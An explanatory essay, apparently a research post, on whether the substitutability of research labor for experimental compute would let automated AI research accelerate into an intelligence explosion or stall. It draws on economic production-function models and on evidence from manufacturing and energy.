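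Davidson wrote in 2025 that he wasn't sure he disagreed with Epoch AI about the overall outcome. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, who argued for a low elasticity on the Dwarkesh Podcast, now sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. That probability would fit within Davidson's range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the *AI 2027* scenario, puts it above 50%. Both forecasts have a deadline and don't require hardware to stay fixed, so Erdil could give the same 20% whether he thought σ was 0.7 or 0.9.

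## The case that the elasticity falls as automation proceeds

σ could fall as automation proceeds, though Davidson expects it to rise as labs redesign research around abundant labor. Parker Whitfill, who estimated σ from company data with Cheryl Wu, agreed with a commenter that it might not stay constant over the many orders of magnitude that automation would add. He wrote that if σ fell over time, progress might take off for a while and then fizzle once σ dropped below one. He raised this as a possibility in a comment thread and had not yet written it up. Most of the arguments that could support it come from other researchers, who were usually discussing something else.

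### Running out of easy ways to save compute

Labs will presumably start with the easiest ways to save compute, such as catching bugs before launch and stopping hopeless runs. Each further saving will take more labor, and eventually there may be no savings left.

A constant σ can already explain some of the growing difficulty of saving compute. Suppose a lab wants to maintain today's pace while repeatedly halving its experimental compute, and labor and compute start with equal weights. If σ = 1, each halving takes twice the labor. If σ stays at 0.71, the first halving takes 2.6 times the labor, the second takes another 11 times, and the third is impossible with any amount of labor. So evidence that savings are getting harder to find supports a low σ as much as a falling one. σ falls only if the savings run out faster than the CES formula predicts.

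Some easy gains that researchers have used up were never substitutes for compute in experiments. Tadepalli gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and training data. Nobody can discover these again, so the next improvement takes more research effort. The exponent φ in the growth equation captures these diminishing returns, which don't change how much labor it takes to replace an experiment. The same is true of what Cunningham and colleagues call low ceilings. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, researchers can at most double that.

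*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In this benchmark, one AI model designs experiments and another writes the code and runs them, with 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip, for each attempt. Making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

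The extra thinking looks like a poor deal at that price because the experiments were tiny. Forty hours on the chip cost $100 at the benchmark's rate. If the same amount of thinking saved the same fraction of a project a thousand times larger, it would easily pay for itself.

The savings haven't obviously started to run out, either. Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. But the improvement came from better models, not from more copies of the same one. Jaffe and Sherburn think it came mostly from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found none with a newly invented component. They warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on novel ideas.

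Small-scale questions could run out too. If abundant labor answered every question that small runs can answer, only questions that need large runs would remain, and extra labor would replace less compute than before. That would be a real fall in σ. It is more likely if many important advances work only at large scale, which Epoch AI considers a compute bottleneck. But new architectures would raise new small-scale questions, so the supply isn't fixed.

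### The work that automation leaves behind

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where verifying results takes few resources, as in making inference more efficient, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. If the work that takes more resources to verify is also the work that needs large training runs, automation will leave labs with a growing share of compute-heavy tasks. Economists call this pattern the Baumol effect. Tasks that improve slowly make up a growing share of total cost and eventually limit the overall rate of progress. Tadepalli applies the effect to AI research, although the slow tasks in that model are ones only humans can do.

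Uneven progress of this kind can produce a temporary "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues show with two algorithms whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each of the two algorithms accounts for half of the cost. If AI makes the second one ten times more efficient, overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited progress on the second would at most double it. This formula is a CES function with a constant elasticity of 0.5 between the two algorithms, so progress can spurt and then stall without any elasticity falling. The elasticity between labor and compute can fall only if labor is worse at replacing compute in some kinds of work than in others, and the lab spends a growing share of its resources on the kinds where labor is worse.

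The elasticity could fall as automation proceeds because results still have to be checked at scale. AI researchers might build simulators that predict how experiments will turn out, but they would still have to check the predictions. As Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, testing whether an innovation works at the scale of a frontier training run takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

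Suppose that every advance needs a final check that uses a fixed amount of compute, and that these checks now take 5% of a lab's experimental compute. In the rest of the work, labor and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of one. However good its predictions become, the lab can't exceed 20 times today's pace, because the checks would then take up all its chips. The overall σ is about 0.98 today, which is indistinguishable from one in practice. With 900 times today's labor, it would be 0.62, and the pace would be 15 times today's instead of the 30 times it would be without the checks. The lab could use less compute on checks by testing many improvements in one large run, but it would learn less about which of them had worked.

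Random variation is a weaker reason to expect a limit. Jaffe and Sherburn reran experiments with new random seeds and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have about a third of the error of someone who guessed the previous score. But a real run has the same randomness, so this doesn't give the lab a reason to run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

### AI researchers and experiments share the same chips

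A lab with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between AI researchers and experiments. Suppose the chips could either run all of today's experiments or supply 900 times today's labor. With σ = 1 and equal weights, the lab should divide them evenly. Progress is then 15 times today's rate, compared with 30 times if the labor needed no chips. With σ = 0.71, the lab should keep 87% of its chips for experiments, and progress is 3.5 times today's rate, compared with 4.8 times if the labor needed no chips.

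As AI researchers become cheaper to run, a lab should move chips from researchers to experiments if σ is below one, and from experiments to researchers if σ is above one. Labs' spending could therefore help show which is true, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research spending labs devote to inference. The hundredfold rise in coding inference as a share of OpenAI's research compute is consistent with a σ above one, but also with OpenAI's models having only just become good enough to use.

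Competition for chips limits how much AI labor a lab can have, whatever that labor can do, but it doesn't itself lower σ. In Tadepalli's model, even teaching AI to do more tasks brings only limited gains, because the same inference compute has to cover all of them. For example, if a lab has nine times as much AI labor as human labor, then once AI can do more than 90% of the tasks, it is spread so thin that people go back to doing some of the tasks it had automated.

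In the toy example in Forethought's note, AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, which would take far more compute than running the experiment directly. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token, or word fragment, it writes. If it used one token per operation, an experiment that normally takes an hour would occupy the same chips for 200 billion hours, or over 20 million years.

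AI labor therefore replaces experimental compute only when the thinking takes less compute than the experiment would have. Theory, small runs and a closer look at old results can all provide such shortcuts. The toy example doesn't show that there will always be another shortcut, so it gives no reason to expect σ to stay at one or above as labor grows.

### An elasticity that varies with the input ratio

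The CES formula can't represent a falling σ, but economists have developed functions that can. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, propose a family of them in which σ changes by a fixed percentage whenever some other variable changes by 1%. In one version, that variable is the ratio of the two inputs:

σ = σ₀ · (k/k₀)^ψ

Let k be research labor per unit of compute, and let σ₀ and k₀ be today's values of σ and k. If ψ is negative, σ falls as labor becomes abundant relative to compute. This function can describe Whitfill's scenario because it lets σ cross one, whereas some older functions with a variable elasticity keep σ on the same side of one at every input ratio.

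Take σ₀ = 1.25 and ψ = −0.1, so that σ falls by about a fifth each time labor per unit of compute grows tenfold. These numbers are purely illustrative. If s is the percentage by which 1% more labor speeds up research, and s is one half today, then with k₀ = 1 the equations in Growiec and Muck give

s/(1 − s) = k · exp[8(1 − k^0.1)]

Adding up the effects of many small increases in labor, with compute held fixed, gives the pace of progress:

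| Labor | σ | Pace with falling σ | Pace if σ stays at 1 | Pace if σ stays at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 0.99 | 3.5 times today's | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 12 times | 10 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.63 | 28 times | 32 times | 96 times |
| 10,000 times | 0.50 | 39 times | 100 times | 652 times |
| 100,000 times | 0.40 | 41 times | 316 times | 5,033 times |

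For labor up to a thousand times today's level, a falling σ gives a pace of research within a fifth of that for σ = 1, but the pace never exceeds about 41 times today's, however much labor is added. A lab could therefore increase its labor a thousandfold with little sign of a ceiling and then reach one. Similarly, to keep today's pace with less compute, a lab must roughly double its labor for each of the first four halvings of compute and multiply it by 4.5 for the fifth, and no amount of labor can make up for the sixth.

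Under the same growth assumptions as before (λ = 1, φ = 0), a lab that starts with 900 times today's labor makes about three and a half years' worth of software progress in the first year on this path. It would make the same progress with a constant σ of 0.91, though the ceiling would be 25 times higher.

With φ = 0, progress slows from the start. A takeoff happens only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Suppose φ = 0.7 and AI labor starts at today's level and grows in proportion to algorithm quality. Progress then accelerates as long as s is above 1 − φ, or 0.3. It peaks at 3.6 times the starting rate, when algorithms are about 700 times better, and falls back to the starting rate when they are about 240,000 times better. If φ = 0.4, progress never accelerates, because s would have to exceed 0.6 and it never rises above 0.56.

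In this example, σ drops below one at only nine times today's labor, long before the slowdown. Labor's contribution starts to shrink at that point, but it can stay large enough to sustain acceleration for some time. Despite the eventual slowdown, the lab's software improves 100,000-fold in about five years, half the time it would take at today's rate of threefold a year.

Some evidence of a falling elasticity comes from outside AI. Growiec and Muck reject a constant σ between capital and labor in the US economy. They estimate that it stayed around 0.8 to 0.9 from 1948 until the 1980s and has declined since. It tends to be lower when effective labor, which counts better technology as extra workers, is abundant relative to capital. A skeptic would predict a decline in AI research too, but the US σ was below one throughout, so it never made the fall from above one to below one that the takeoff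 and fizzle depend on.

### Replenishing the substitutes

One objection is that researchers will keep finding new methods. In the worked example, these methods would have to raise σ by about 26% for every tenfold increase in labor just to offset its fall. A reliable way to predict the results of large runs from small ones could raise σ by more than that at once, after which σ might fall again until the next discovery. The function in the example can't represent this pattern, because its σ moves in only one direction as labor grows. But Growiec and Muck note that growth models that nest one CES function inside another can produce an overall elasticity that falls and then rises, or the reverse.

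Nobody knows how often such methods would arrive. More AI researchers would be looking for them, but they would need experiments to test each one, and new methods may get harder to find, as other ideas do. So the past record of new methods is a reason to doubt that σ would decline steadily, but it doesn't rule out a later decline.

Better software might also keep σ from falling by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In the same discussion, Whitfill accepted that if software progress raises both AI labor and effective experimental compute, whether they are complements matters only when one can grow explosively and the other can't. If both grew at the same rate, k would stay the same, and so would σ in the worked example. Better software wouldn't keep σ from falling if only near-frontier experiments count, because the efficiency gains would then cancel out.

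Progress could also take off and then slow because of timing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines the generation time as the length of one cycle of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the generation time can't get any shorter, which could happen at any σ.

A slowdown alone would therefore not show that σ had fallen. If ideas had simply become harder to find, the progress from extra chips and from extra AI researchers would fall by the same proportion. If σ had fallen below one because labor had become very abundant, extra researchers would add very little, while extra chips would speed up research almost in proportion to their number.

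## How rigid research methods can add up to flexible research

Whether the elasticity rises or falls as labor becomes abundant depends on which research methods a lab could switch to. A single method can be very rigid. For example, a lab that tests every idea in a full-size training run needs the same compute per idea however many researchers it has. But research as a whole can be more flexible than any single method, because a lab can change methods or move resources between projects. Economists worked out how this happens in factories and national economies. In his note for Forethought, Davidson relied on one of their models, by Charles Jones, to argue that labs would reorganize around abundant AI labor.

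### The outer edge of all known methods

*Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones 2003) treats a production technique as an idea, much like a recipe, that works well with one ratio of inputs and much less well with others. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004) develops this into a fuller theory. Jones's inputs are capital and labor, but the same mathematics applies to experimental compute and research labor.

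Two numbers describe each research method. Let a be the progress it yields per unit of labor when there is plenty of compute, and b the progress it yields per unit of compute when there is plenty of labor. A completely rigid method then gives

Y = min(bK, aL)

where K is experimental compute, L is research labor and Y is the pace of progress, as before. The method suits only one ratio of labor to compute, which is b/a. If the lab has more labor than that, the extra researchers have nothing to do.

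But a lab can switch methods as its ratio of labor to compute changes, choosing the known method that yields the most progress with what it has. The best result at each combination of labor and compute defines what Jones calls the global production function. Its elasticity depends on how the known methods are distributed, and may be very different from the elasticity of each method.

Suppose the best known methods form a menu on which a higher b always comes with a lower a:

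b = N · a^(−m)

Here N grows as researchers discover better methods, and m is a constant. The lab gets the most from its inputs when neither is idle, so it chooses the method for which bK = aL. Substituting the menu into this condition gives a^(1 + m) = NK/L, and therefore

Y = aL = (NK)^(1/(1 + m)) · L^(m/(1 + m))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so its elasticity is one, even though each method on the menu has an elasticity of zero. If m = 1, labor and compute have equal weights, and a thousand times the labor gives about 32 times the progress. The lab achieves this by switching to a method that gets about 32 times as much out of each chip and about a thirty-second as much out of each hour of research.

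The result depends on m being constant. On this menu, a lab that gives up 1% of its labor productivity gains m% in compute productivity, no matter how much compute it has already saved. Skeptics about automated research would reject this assumption. If no method could get more than ten times as much out of each chip as today's methods do, progress could never be more than ten times as fast as it is today. The derivation shows that σ would equal one if m were constant, but it gives no reason to think that m is constant in AI research.

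### Methods found at random

Jones offers a reason why a menu might have this shape. He supposes that researchers discover methods at random, with a and b drawn from independent Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x falls as a power of x, so very high values are rare but not vanishingly so. Let the chance that a exceeds x be proportional to x^(−u), and the chance that b exceeds x to x^(−v).

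A method can produce at least y if b is at least y/K and a is at least y/L. Since the two draws are independent, the chance of this is proportional to

K^v · L^u · y^(−(u + v))

After N draws, the best method typically produces an amount y that any one method has about a one in N chance of reaching. Solving for y shows that output is proportional to (N · K^v · L^u)^(1/(u + v)), which is again a Cobb–Douglas function, with a weight of v/(u + v) on compute. The elasticity is one because doubling the labor multiplies the chance that a method reaches a given output by the same factor, however much labor there already is.

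Jones checked this in a simulation with somewhat flexible methods, each with an elasticity of 0.5. He generated about 500 methods, recorded the best output at one randomly chosen input ratio, and repeated this 1,000 times. The theory predicted that 1% more capital per worker would raise output per worker by 0.333%, and the simulation gave 0.325%. But capital per worker explained only 73% of the variation in output (measured in logarithms). The rest came from chance differences in which methods were generated. AI research has only one history of discoveries, so even if the theory is right on average, the field could by chance lack the methods it needs.

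The model also assumes that researchers keep finding very good methods. Jones explains when this would happen by comparing incomes with heights. When a new person breaks the record for the highest income found so far, the chance that they beat it by more than 5% is about the same however high the record was. With heights, that chance shrinks toward zero as the record rises. Studies of patents suggest that the value of ideas is distributed more like income, although in one study a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fits the full range of patent values better. But patent values don't measure how methods substitute one input for another. If every useful experiment needs some minimum amount of compute, the compute productivity of research methods would be distributed more like height.

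Even with Pareto distributions, a finite stock of methods limits what extra labor can add. Once a lab is using the method with the highest b anyone has found, extra labor adds nothing if that method is rigid. To raise the highest b tenfold, researchers must discover about 10^v times as many methods. That is ten times as many if v = 1, a value within the range Jones reports from studies of patents and scientific productivity, and about 316 times as many if v = 2.5, the value in his simulation.

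Jones wanted a long-run elasticity of exactly one to explain why US economic growth had shown no trend for 125 years even though capital equipment kept getting cheaper. Standard theory could explain this only with a Cobb–Douglas function, whose elasticity is one. Nobody has observed a similar pattern in AI research. AI research also resembles a single industry more than a national economy, and single industries fit the theory less well. With a Cobb–Douglas function, and inputs paid according to what they contribute, capital's share of income should stay constant. In the US motor vehicle industry it fell from 41% in 1960 to 22% in 1996, and in agriculture it rose from 25% to 42%.

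### Research with a thousand times the labor

The 2003 paper also has a simple function for an economy that is still adapting. With general productivity held constant, it is

Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) · (K\*)^α · (L\*)^(1 − α)

K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labor that suit the lab's current methods. The bracketed part is a CES function with a negative ρ, so it describes what happens when the inputs change but the methods don't. When the lab has exactly K\* and L\*, that part equals one, leaving a Cobb–Douglas function.

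Suppose ρ = −0.4, labor and compute have equal weights, and compute stays at 1 while labor rises from 1 to 1,000. The pace of progress then depends on how far the lab has adapted its methods. In the middle row of the table, the methods suit about 32 times today's labor, which is halfway from 1 to 1,000 on a log scale.

| Labor that the methods suit | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling with these methods and unlimited labor | Gain from 1% more labor |
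|---|---|---|---|
| Today's (no adaptation) | 4.9 times today's | 5.7 times today's | 0.06% |
| 32 times today's (halfway) | 18 times | 32 times | 0.20% |
| 1,000 times today's (full adaptation) | 32 times | 179 times | 0.50% |

A lab that adapts only halfway still gets almost four times as much progress as one that keeps its old methods. But every set of methods has its own ceiling, so a lab whose labor keeps growing has to keep adapting.

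With only today's labor, research using the fully adapted methods would run at about 15% of today's pace, because most of the chips would be idle. A lab with scarce researchers therefore has no reason to use or look for them, so their absence from current practice is weak evidence that they don't exist.

Adaptation might also happen in jumps. Jones simulated a century of growth in which nearly a million techniques were discovered, and the economy used one technique for a while before switching to another. Capital's share of income drifted down as capital accumulated between switches, then jumped back up when the economy adopted a better-suited technique. In a lab with growing AI labor, the value of extra labor would similarly fall between changes of method. A few months of falling returns would then be weak evidence about the long-run elasticity, even if σ for the current methods were well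 below one.

The figure of 32 comes from assuming that the function is Cobb–Douglas once the lab has fully adapted. Jones calls this assumption "somewhat arbitrary" before offering the random-discovery model to justify it.

### When the long-run elasticity stays below one

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, work out the long-run elasticity for a smooth menu of any shape, as long as a firm has a single best choice that isn't at the very end of the menu. If σ_SR is the short-run elasticity and σ_LR the long-run elasticity, then

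σ_LR = σ_SR + (1 − σ_SR)² / (1 − σ_SR − c)

where c measures how the menu curves when both productivities are on logarithmic scales. The second term can't be negative, because c has to be smaller than 1 − σ_SR for the firm to have a best choice. The long-run elasticity is therefore never lower than the short-run elasticity. This makes sense, since the option to change methods can only make it easier to adjust to a new price.

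This higher long-run elasticity can still be below one. Jones's menu is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so c = 0 and the formula gives exactly one. If c is negative, each further percentage gain in compute productivity requires giving up more labor productivity than the last, and the elasticity is below one. If c is positive, each further gain requires giving up less, and the elasticity is above one.

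The next table shows the results for a lab with a short-run σ of 0.71, equal weights on labor and compute, and a menu with the same c everywhere. Under these assumptions, the long-run function is also a CES function.

| Curvature of the menu (c) | Long-run σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other methods | 0.71 | 4.9 times today's | 5.7 times today's |
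| −1 | 0.78 | 7.2 times | 11 times |
| −0.5 | 0.82 | 9.4 times | 23 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | none |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 68 times | none |

With c = −0.5, the lab can at first gain 1% in compute productivity by giving up 1% in labor productivity. After it has raised the ratio of compute productivity to labor productivity a hundredfold, gaining another 1% requires giving up 10%. The lab keeps finding ways to save compute, but they sacrifice more and more labor productivity. It makes about twice as much progress as it would with its old methods, but it still has a ceiling of 23. Labs could therefore redesign research around abundant labor, as Davidson expects, and still be limited by compute, as skeptics expect.

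The formula compares the short-run and long-run elasticities at the same input ratio, so it also allows the elasticity to fall during automation. If the menu bends more sharply toward its labor-heavy end, the long-run elasticity can fall as labor grows while staying above the short-run elasticity at every point. If the menu ends there, the formula stops applying, and a lab that has reached the end has only the short-run elasticity of its last method.

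The random-discovery model can also produce a long-run elasticity below one. Jones assumed that how well a method uses one input is unrelated to how well it uses the other. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, points out that Jones gives no reason for this assumption and that there is no empirical evidence about it. Growiec keeps the Pareto distributions but lets the two productivities be correlated. If both distributions have the same exponent, u, and each method is nearly rigid, the overall elasticity becomes

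σ = 1/(1 + uδ)

where δ is zero if the productivities are independent and positive if methods that use one input well tend to use the other well too. With a positive δ, the best methods are mostly good all-rounders. A lab then has less to gain from switching methods when its inputs change, because the method it already uses is often still the best one available.

A weak correlation can make a large difference. With u = 1 and δ = 0.4, σ is 0.71, and the ceiling is again about 6. Of two methods picked at random, the one that used compute better would then also use labor better 58% of the time, compared with 50% with no correlation. If each method were somewhat flexible, with its own σ of 0.71, the same correlation would give an overall σ of 0.83, the bottom of the range Davidson considers most likely.

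In AI research, the correlation could be positive or negative. Reliable code and good theory save both labor and compute. An automated search over hundreds of model settings saves labor but uses a lot of compute, and a careful study of old training logs does the reverse. If trade-offs like these dominate, δ is negative and σ is above one. In Growiec's model, however, progress then eventually stops, because at some point every further gain in the productivity of one input would lower the productivity of the other.

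### Shifting resources between projects

A lab can also substitute labor for compute without changing any of its methods, by doing more of its labor-heavy projects and fewer of its compute-heavy ones. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in the 1950s that this effect can be large. As Jones explains, Houthakker imagined many firms, each with fixed input requirements and limited capacity. If those requirements follow Pareto distributions, the firms' total output is a Cobb–Douglas function of their total inputs, even though no individual firm can substitute one input for the other.

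Jones objects to the capacity limits in Houthakker's model because a firm should be able to use its best idea for everything it makes. Some limit of this kind seems realistic in research, because researchers can reuse a good method but can answer a particular question only once.

Suppose a lab can shift between two kinds of project, and each finished project contributes one unit of progress. A compute-heavy project needs one unit of labor and ten of compute, and a labor-heavy project needs ten of labor and one of compute. The lab has 110 units of compute.

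With 110 units of labor, the lab can finish ten projects of each kind, so its output is 20. If it gets more labor, it can replace a compute-heavy project with ten labor-heavy ones, which together use the same ten units of compute. Each replacement requires 99 more units of labor and adds nine projects to output. The lab can keep doing this until it has 1,100 units of labor, when all its projects are labor-heavy and its output is 110. Further labor adds nothing, because every project needs at least one unit of compute.

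Ten times the labor has therefore made the lab 5.5 times as productive, although neither kind of project became more flexible. Between 110 and 1,100 units, each extra unit of labor adds as much output as the last, and the elasticity between labor and compute is infinite. At 1,100 units, the elasticity drops to zero. Someone who studied the lab before it reached 1,100 units of labor might conclude that compute would never limit it.

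If researchers found a third kind of project, which needed 100 units of labor and a tenth of a unit of compute, the maximum output would rise to 1,100, but the lab would need 110,000 units of labor to reach it. A Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights would also give ten times the output for a hundred times the labor, and the three kinds of project lie on a Jones menu with m = 1. For output to keep growing this way, researchers would have to keep finding kinds of project that need a tenth as much compute as the last.

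The example also assumes that the results of different projects add up. Suppose instead that every advance takes one project of each kind, perhaps because small studies produce ideas and large training runs test them. The lab could then make ten advances with 110 units of labor, and any labor beyond that would add nothing. The projects are the same as before, but the lab can no longer shift resources from one kind to the other.

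### The evidence from manufacturing

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured both kinds of substitution in US factories. When wages rise, each plant replaces some labor with capital. The plants that already rely more on capital also gain customers, because their costs rise by less. In the simplest version of the model, the overall elasticity is

σ_total = (1 − χ) · σ_plant + χ · ε

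where σ_plant is the elasticity within a plant and ε measures how readily customers switch between plants' products. The heterogeneity index, χ, measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs. It is zero if every plant has the same share, and one if each plant uses only capital or only labor.

The elasticity within plants was between 0.3 and 0.5, and the heterogeneity index averaged about 0.1 in 1987. In a fuller model that includes materials, the figure corresponding to ε averaged 2.9. With a σ_plant of 0.44, these numbers give a σ_total of 0.69, close to the average of 0.68 that Oberfield and Raval found for individual industries. For manufacturing as a whole, they estimate 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007. Shifts between plants therefore added considerable flexibility but left the elasticity well below one.

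Epoch AI based its argument against a software intelligence explosion on an elasticity of 0.7, which comes from an earlier version of this work, Oberfield and Raval (2014). That version found that the elasticity had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970 and was substantially higher in less-developed countries. The published version gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline. With equal weights, that range implies a ceiling of two to five times today's pace, and Epoch AI's figure gives the upper end.

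One of Forethought's reasons for discounting estimates like these, that most capture only short-run adjustment, applies less to this one. Oberfield and Raval compared plants in areas with different wages. Those differences last for decades, so the plants had time to choose methods that suited local wages. In a separate analysis that followed the same plants over time, Oberfield and Raval found a within-plant elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. The long-run figure is higher, as León-Ledesma and Satchi's formula implies, but still far below one.

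The estimate leaves out new technology that becomes available to every plant in the country. In Oberfield and Raval's model, if the elasticity is below one, such technology would bring it closer to one but not past it. So the evidence from manufacturing supports a moderate increase in the elasticity after firms adapt, but it can't show how large the increase would be after a thousandfold change in labor.

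### What AI research would need

AI projects may differ from one another more than factories do. In the two-project example, if a unit of labor costs as much as a unit of compute and the lab spends equally on both kinds of project, χ is 0.67, several times the manufacturing average. Because the projects are completely rigid, the simple formula reduces to σ_total = 0.67ε. σ_total is above one only if ε is above about 1.5, so the lab must be able to replace the results of one kind of project with those of the other fairly easily. If the lab needs both kinds of result, ε and σ_total are both close to zero, however different the projects are.

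Shifting between projects helps, then, only if some of a lab's projects use much less compute per researcher than others and the projects' results can be added together. The runs behind Moshi varied enormously in size. But Kyutai's logs don't record the labor spent on each run, and a small run that took an afternoon to set up may have the same ratio of labor to compute as a large one that took a month.

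It is also unclear how far results add up, which may depend on how a lab measures progress. A lab that only wants more useful AI systems can do scaffolding work instead of training research, but a lab that needs a better way to train large models has fewer options.

Researchers can switch methods even if results from different projects can't be added together, but the new method has to do everything the old one did, including any final check at full scale.

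Researchers must also be able to discover labor-heavy methods, which is easier in Jones's model than it would be in AI research. In his model, the number of discoveries grows at a fixed rate regardless of capital and labor, so a shortage of capital never slows the search for methods that use less of it. AI researchers would need compute to test new methods, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might find them very slowly, even if excellent labor-heavy methods exist.

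Nobody has yet measured how well AI research meets these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing estimates of substitutability inconclusive, and suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. Such an experiment would be useful, but a short one would mostly measure how flexible the teams' current methods are. It would miss most of the gains from moving resources between teams and from methods nobody has had a reason to look for.

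## What other industries did when an input became scarce

In Jones's model, researchers discover methods at random, so a shortage of compute doesn't make them more likely to find compute-saving methods. But real inventors tend to look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for innovation whose direction depends on which inputs are scarce and which are abundant. In one well-studied example, the United States came to use less energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

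### Why scarcity attracts invention

The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", so if wages rise, inventors look for ways to save labor. In 1964 Charles Kennedy added the innovation possibilities frontier, a trade-off in which a firm can improve the productivity of one input faster only by improving the other more slowly. If compute makes up 70% of a firm's costs and labor 30%, a 1% gain in compute productivity is worth more than a 1% gain in labor productivity, so the firm puts more of its inventive effort into making compute more productive.

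Kennedy's theory had a gap, as Acemoglu (2014) explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies*. It assumed that firms take their inputs as given and aim for the fastest immediate cut in costs, but it was hard to see why a profit-seeking firm would do that. If a firm instead chose its inputs and technology together, it would face increasing returns. Doubling both its inputs and their productivity would quadruple its output, so the theory would put no limit on its size. Acemoglu and others solved this problem in the late 1990s with models in which separate companies invent technology and sell it at a profit. Kennedy's original rule may still suit an AI lab with a fixed stock of chips, since the lab can't buy more and mostly wants faster progress.

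According to *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), two forces determine what inventors work on. The price effect favors inventions that save the scarce input, because that input is expensive. The market size effect favors inventions that improve the abundant input, because there is more of it to improve. The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger.

For an AI lab, let h be the productivity of experimental compute and q the productivity of research labor. In the CES formula, a 1% gain in h is worth

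α/(1 − α) · (hK/qL)^ρ

times as much as a 1% gain in q. Suppose the two gains are equally valuable today and automation gives the lab 900 times the labor. If σ = 0.71, compute becomes about 13,700 times more valuable relative to labor, unit for unit. But the lab has 900 times as much labor to improve, so a gain in compute productivity ends up about 15 times as valuable as a gain in labor productivity. If σ = 1.25, the relative value of compute rises only 231-fold, which doesn't make up for the 900-fold difference in quantity, and the gain in labor productivity is worth about four times as much. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel.

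A lab limited by compute would therefore have a strong reason to look for ways to save it, as Davidson expects. If σ is above one, the lab would mostly work on making its AI researchers better, but compute would then limit it much less. These ratios measure how valuable an improvement would be, but not how hard it would be to find. A lab that already runs its experiments about as efficiently as anyone can will gain little from looking harder.

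### How much invention can raise the elasticity

Acemoglu's model also gives a long-run elasticity, which includes the response of inventors. It depends on a parameter δ, which measures how far progress on one input builds on earlier progress on that same input. Solving the model's equations for relative prices gives

σ_LR = (1 − δσ) / (2 − σ − δ)

where σ is the elasticity with technology held fixed. At δ = 0, an advance in saving compute builds equally on past work on compute and past work on labor. At δ = 1, it builds only on past work on compute. If σ = 0.71, the long-run elasticity is 0.78 at δ = 0, 0.82 at δ = 0.5 and exactly one at δ = 1. The elasticity rises more when δ is high because each compute-saving invention makes the next one easier to find, so the initial push from scarcity leads to more inventions.

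León-Ledesma and Satchi's formula gives the same result for a menu of existing methods, with their c equal to δ − 1. So models of choosing among known methods and models of inventing new ones both give a long-run elasticity above the short-run one. In Acemoglu's model, the long-run elasticity never exceeds one if σ starts below one. Nobody has estimated δ for AI research. It would be high if, for example, a trick for predicting large runs from small ones mostly led to more tricks of that kind, and low if such tricks depended as much on advances in how AI researchers reason as on earlier tricks.

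Inventors might also change σ itself, for instance by finding a way to use theory to answer questions that now require an experiment. Acemoglu's more general version of the theory allows for this, but we can't infer from the possibility alone how likely it is or whether σ would rise or fall.

Past practice can make it harder to adapt when an input becomes scarce. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that progress is often local, meaning that people improve the techniques they already use, and perhaps some similar ones, but not techniques that suit a very different mix of inputs. AI labs have spent more than a decade improving methods that suit plentiful chips and scarce researchers. Methods that suit scarce chips and plentiful researchers would start out far behind, even if they were just as good in principle.

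### American energy use after the oil shocks

*Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) estimates how easily the US economy can replace fossil energy with capital and labor from one year to the next. It uses a CES function in which energy and the capital–labor mix each have their own level of technology. For any assumed elasticity, data on prices and quantities then imply a history for both technologies. The paper selects the elasticity that makes these histories smoothest, on the assumption that technology changes gradually. The estimate is 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

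Energy's share of national income was about 3% in 1949 and rose and fell with the price of fuel. When the price jumped in the 1970s, businesses kept using nearly as much fuel per unit of output and paid more for it.

This method doesn't separate price changes caused by demand from those caused by supply. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, addressed this problem by using shocks to energy prices, and found a quarterly elasticity of 0.026. The short-run result therefore seems reliable.

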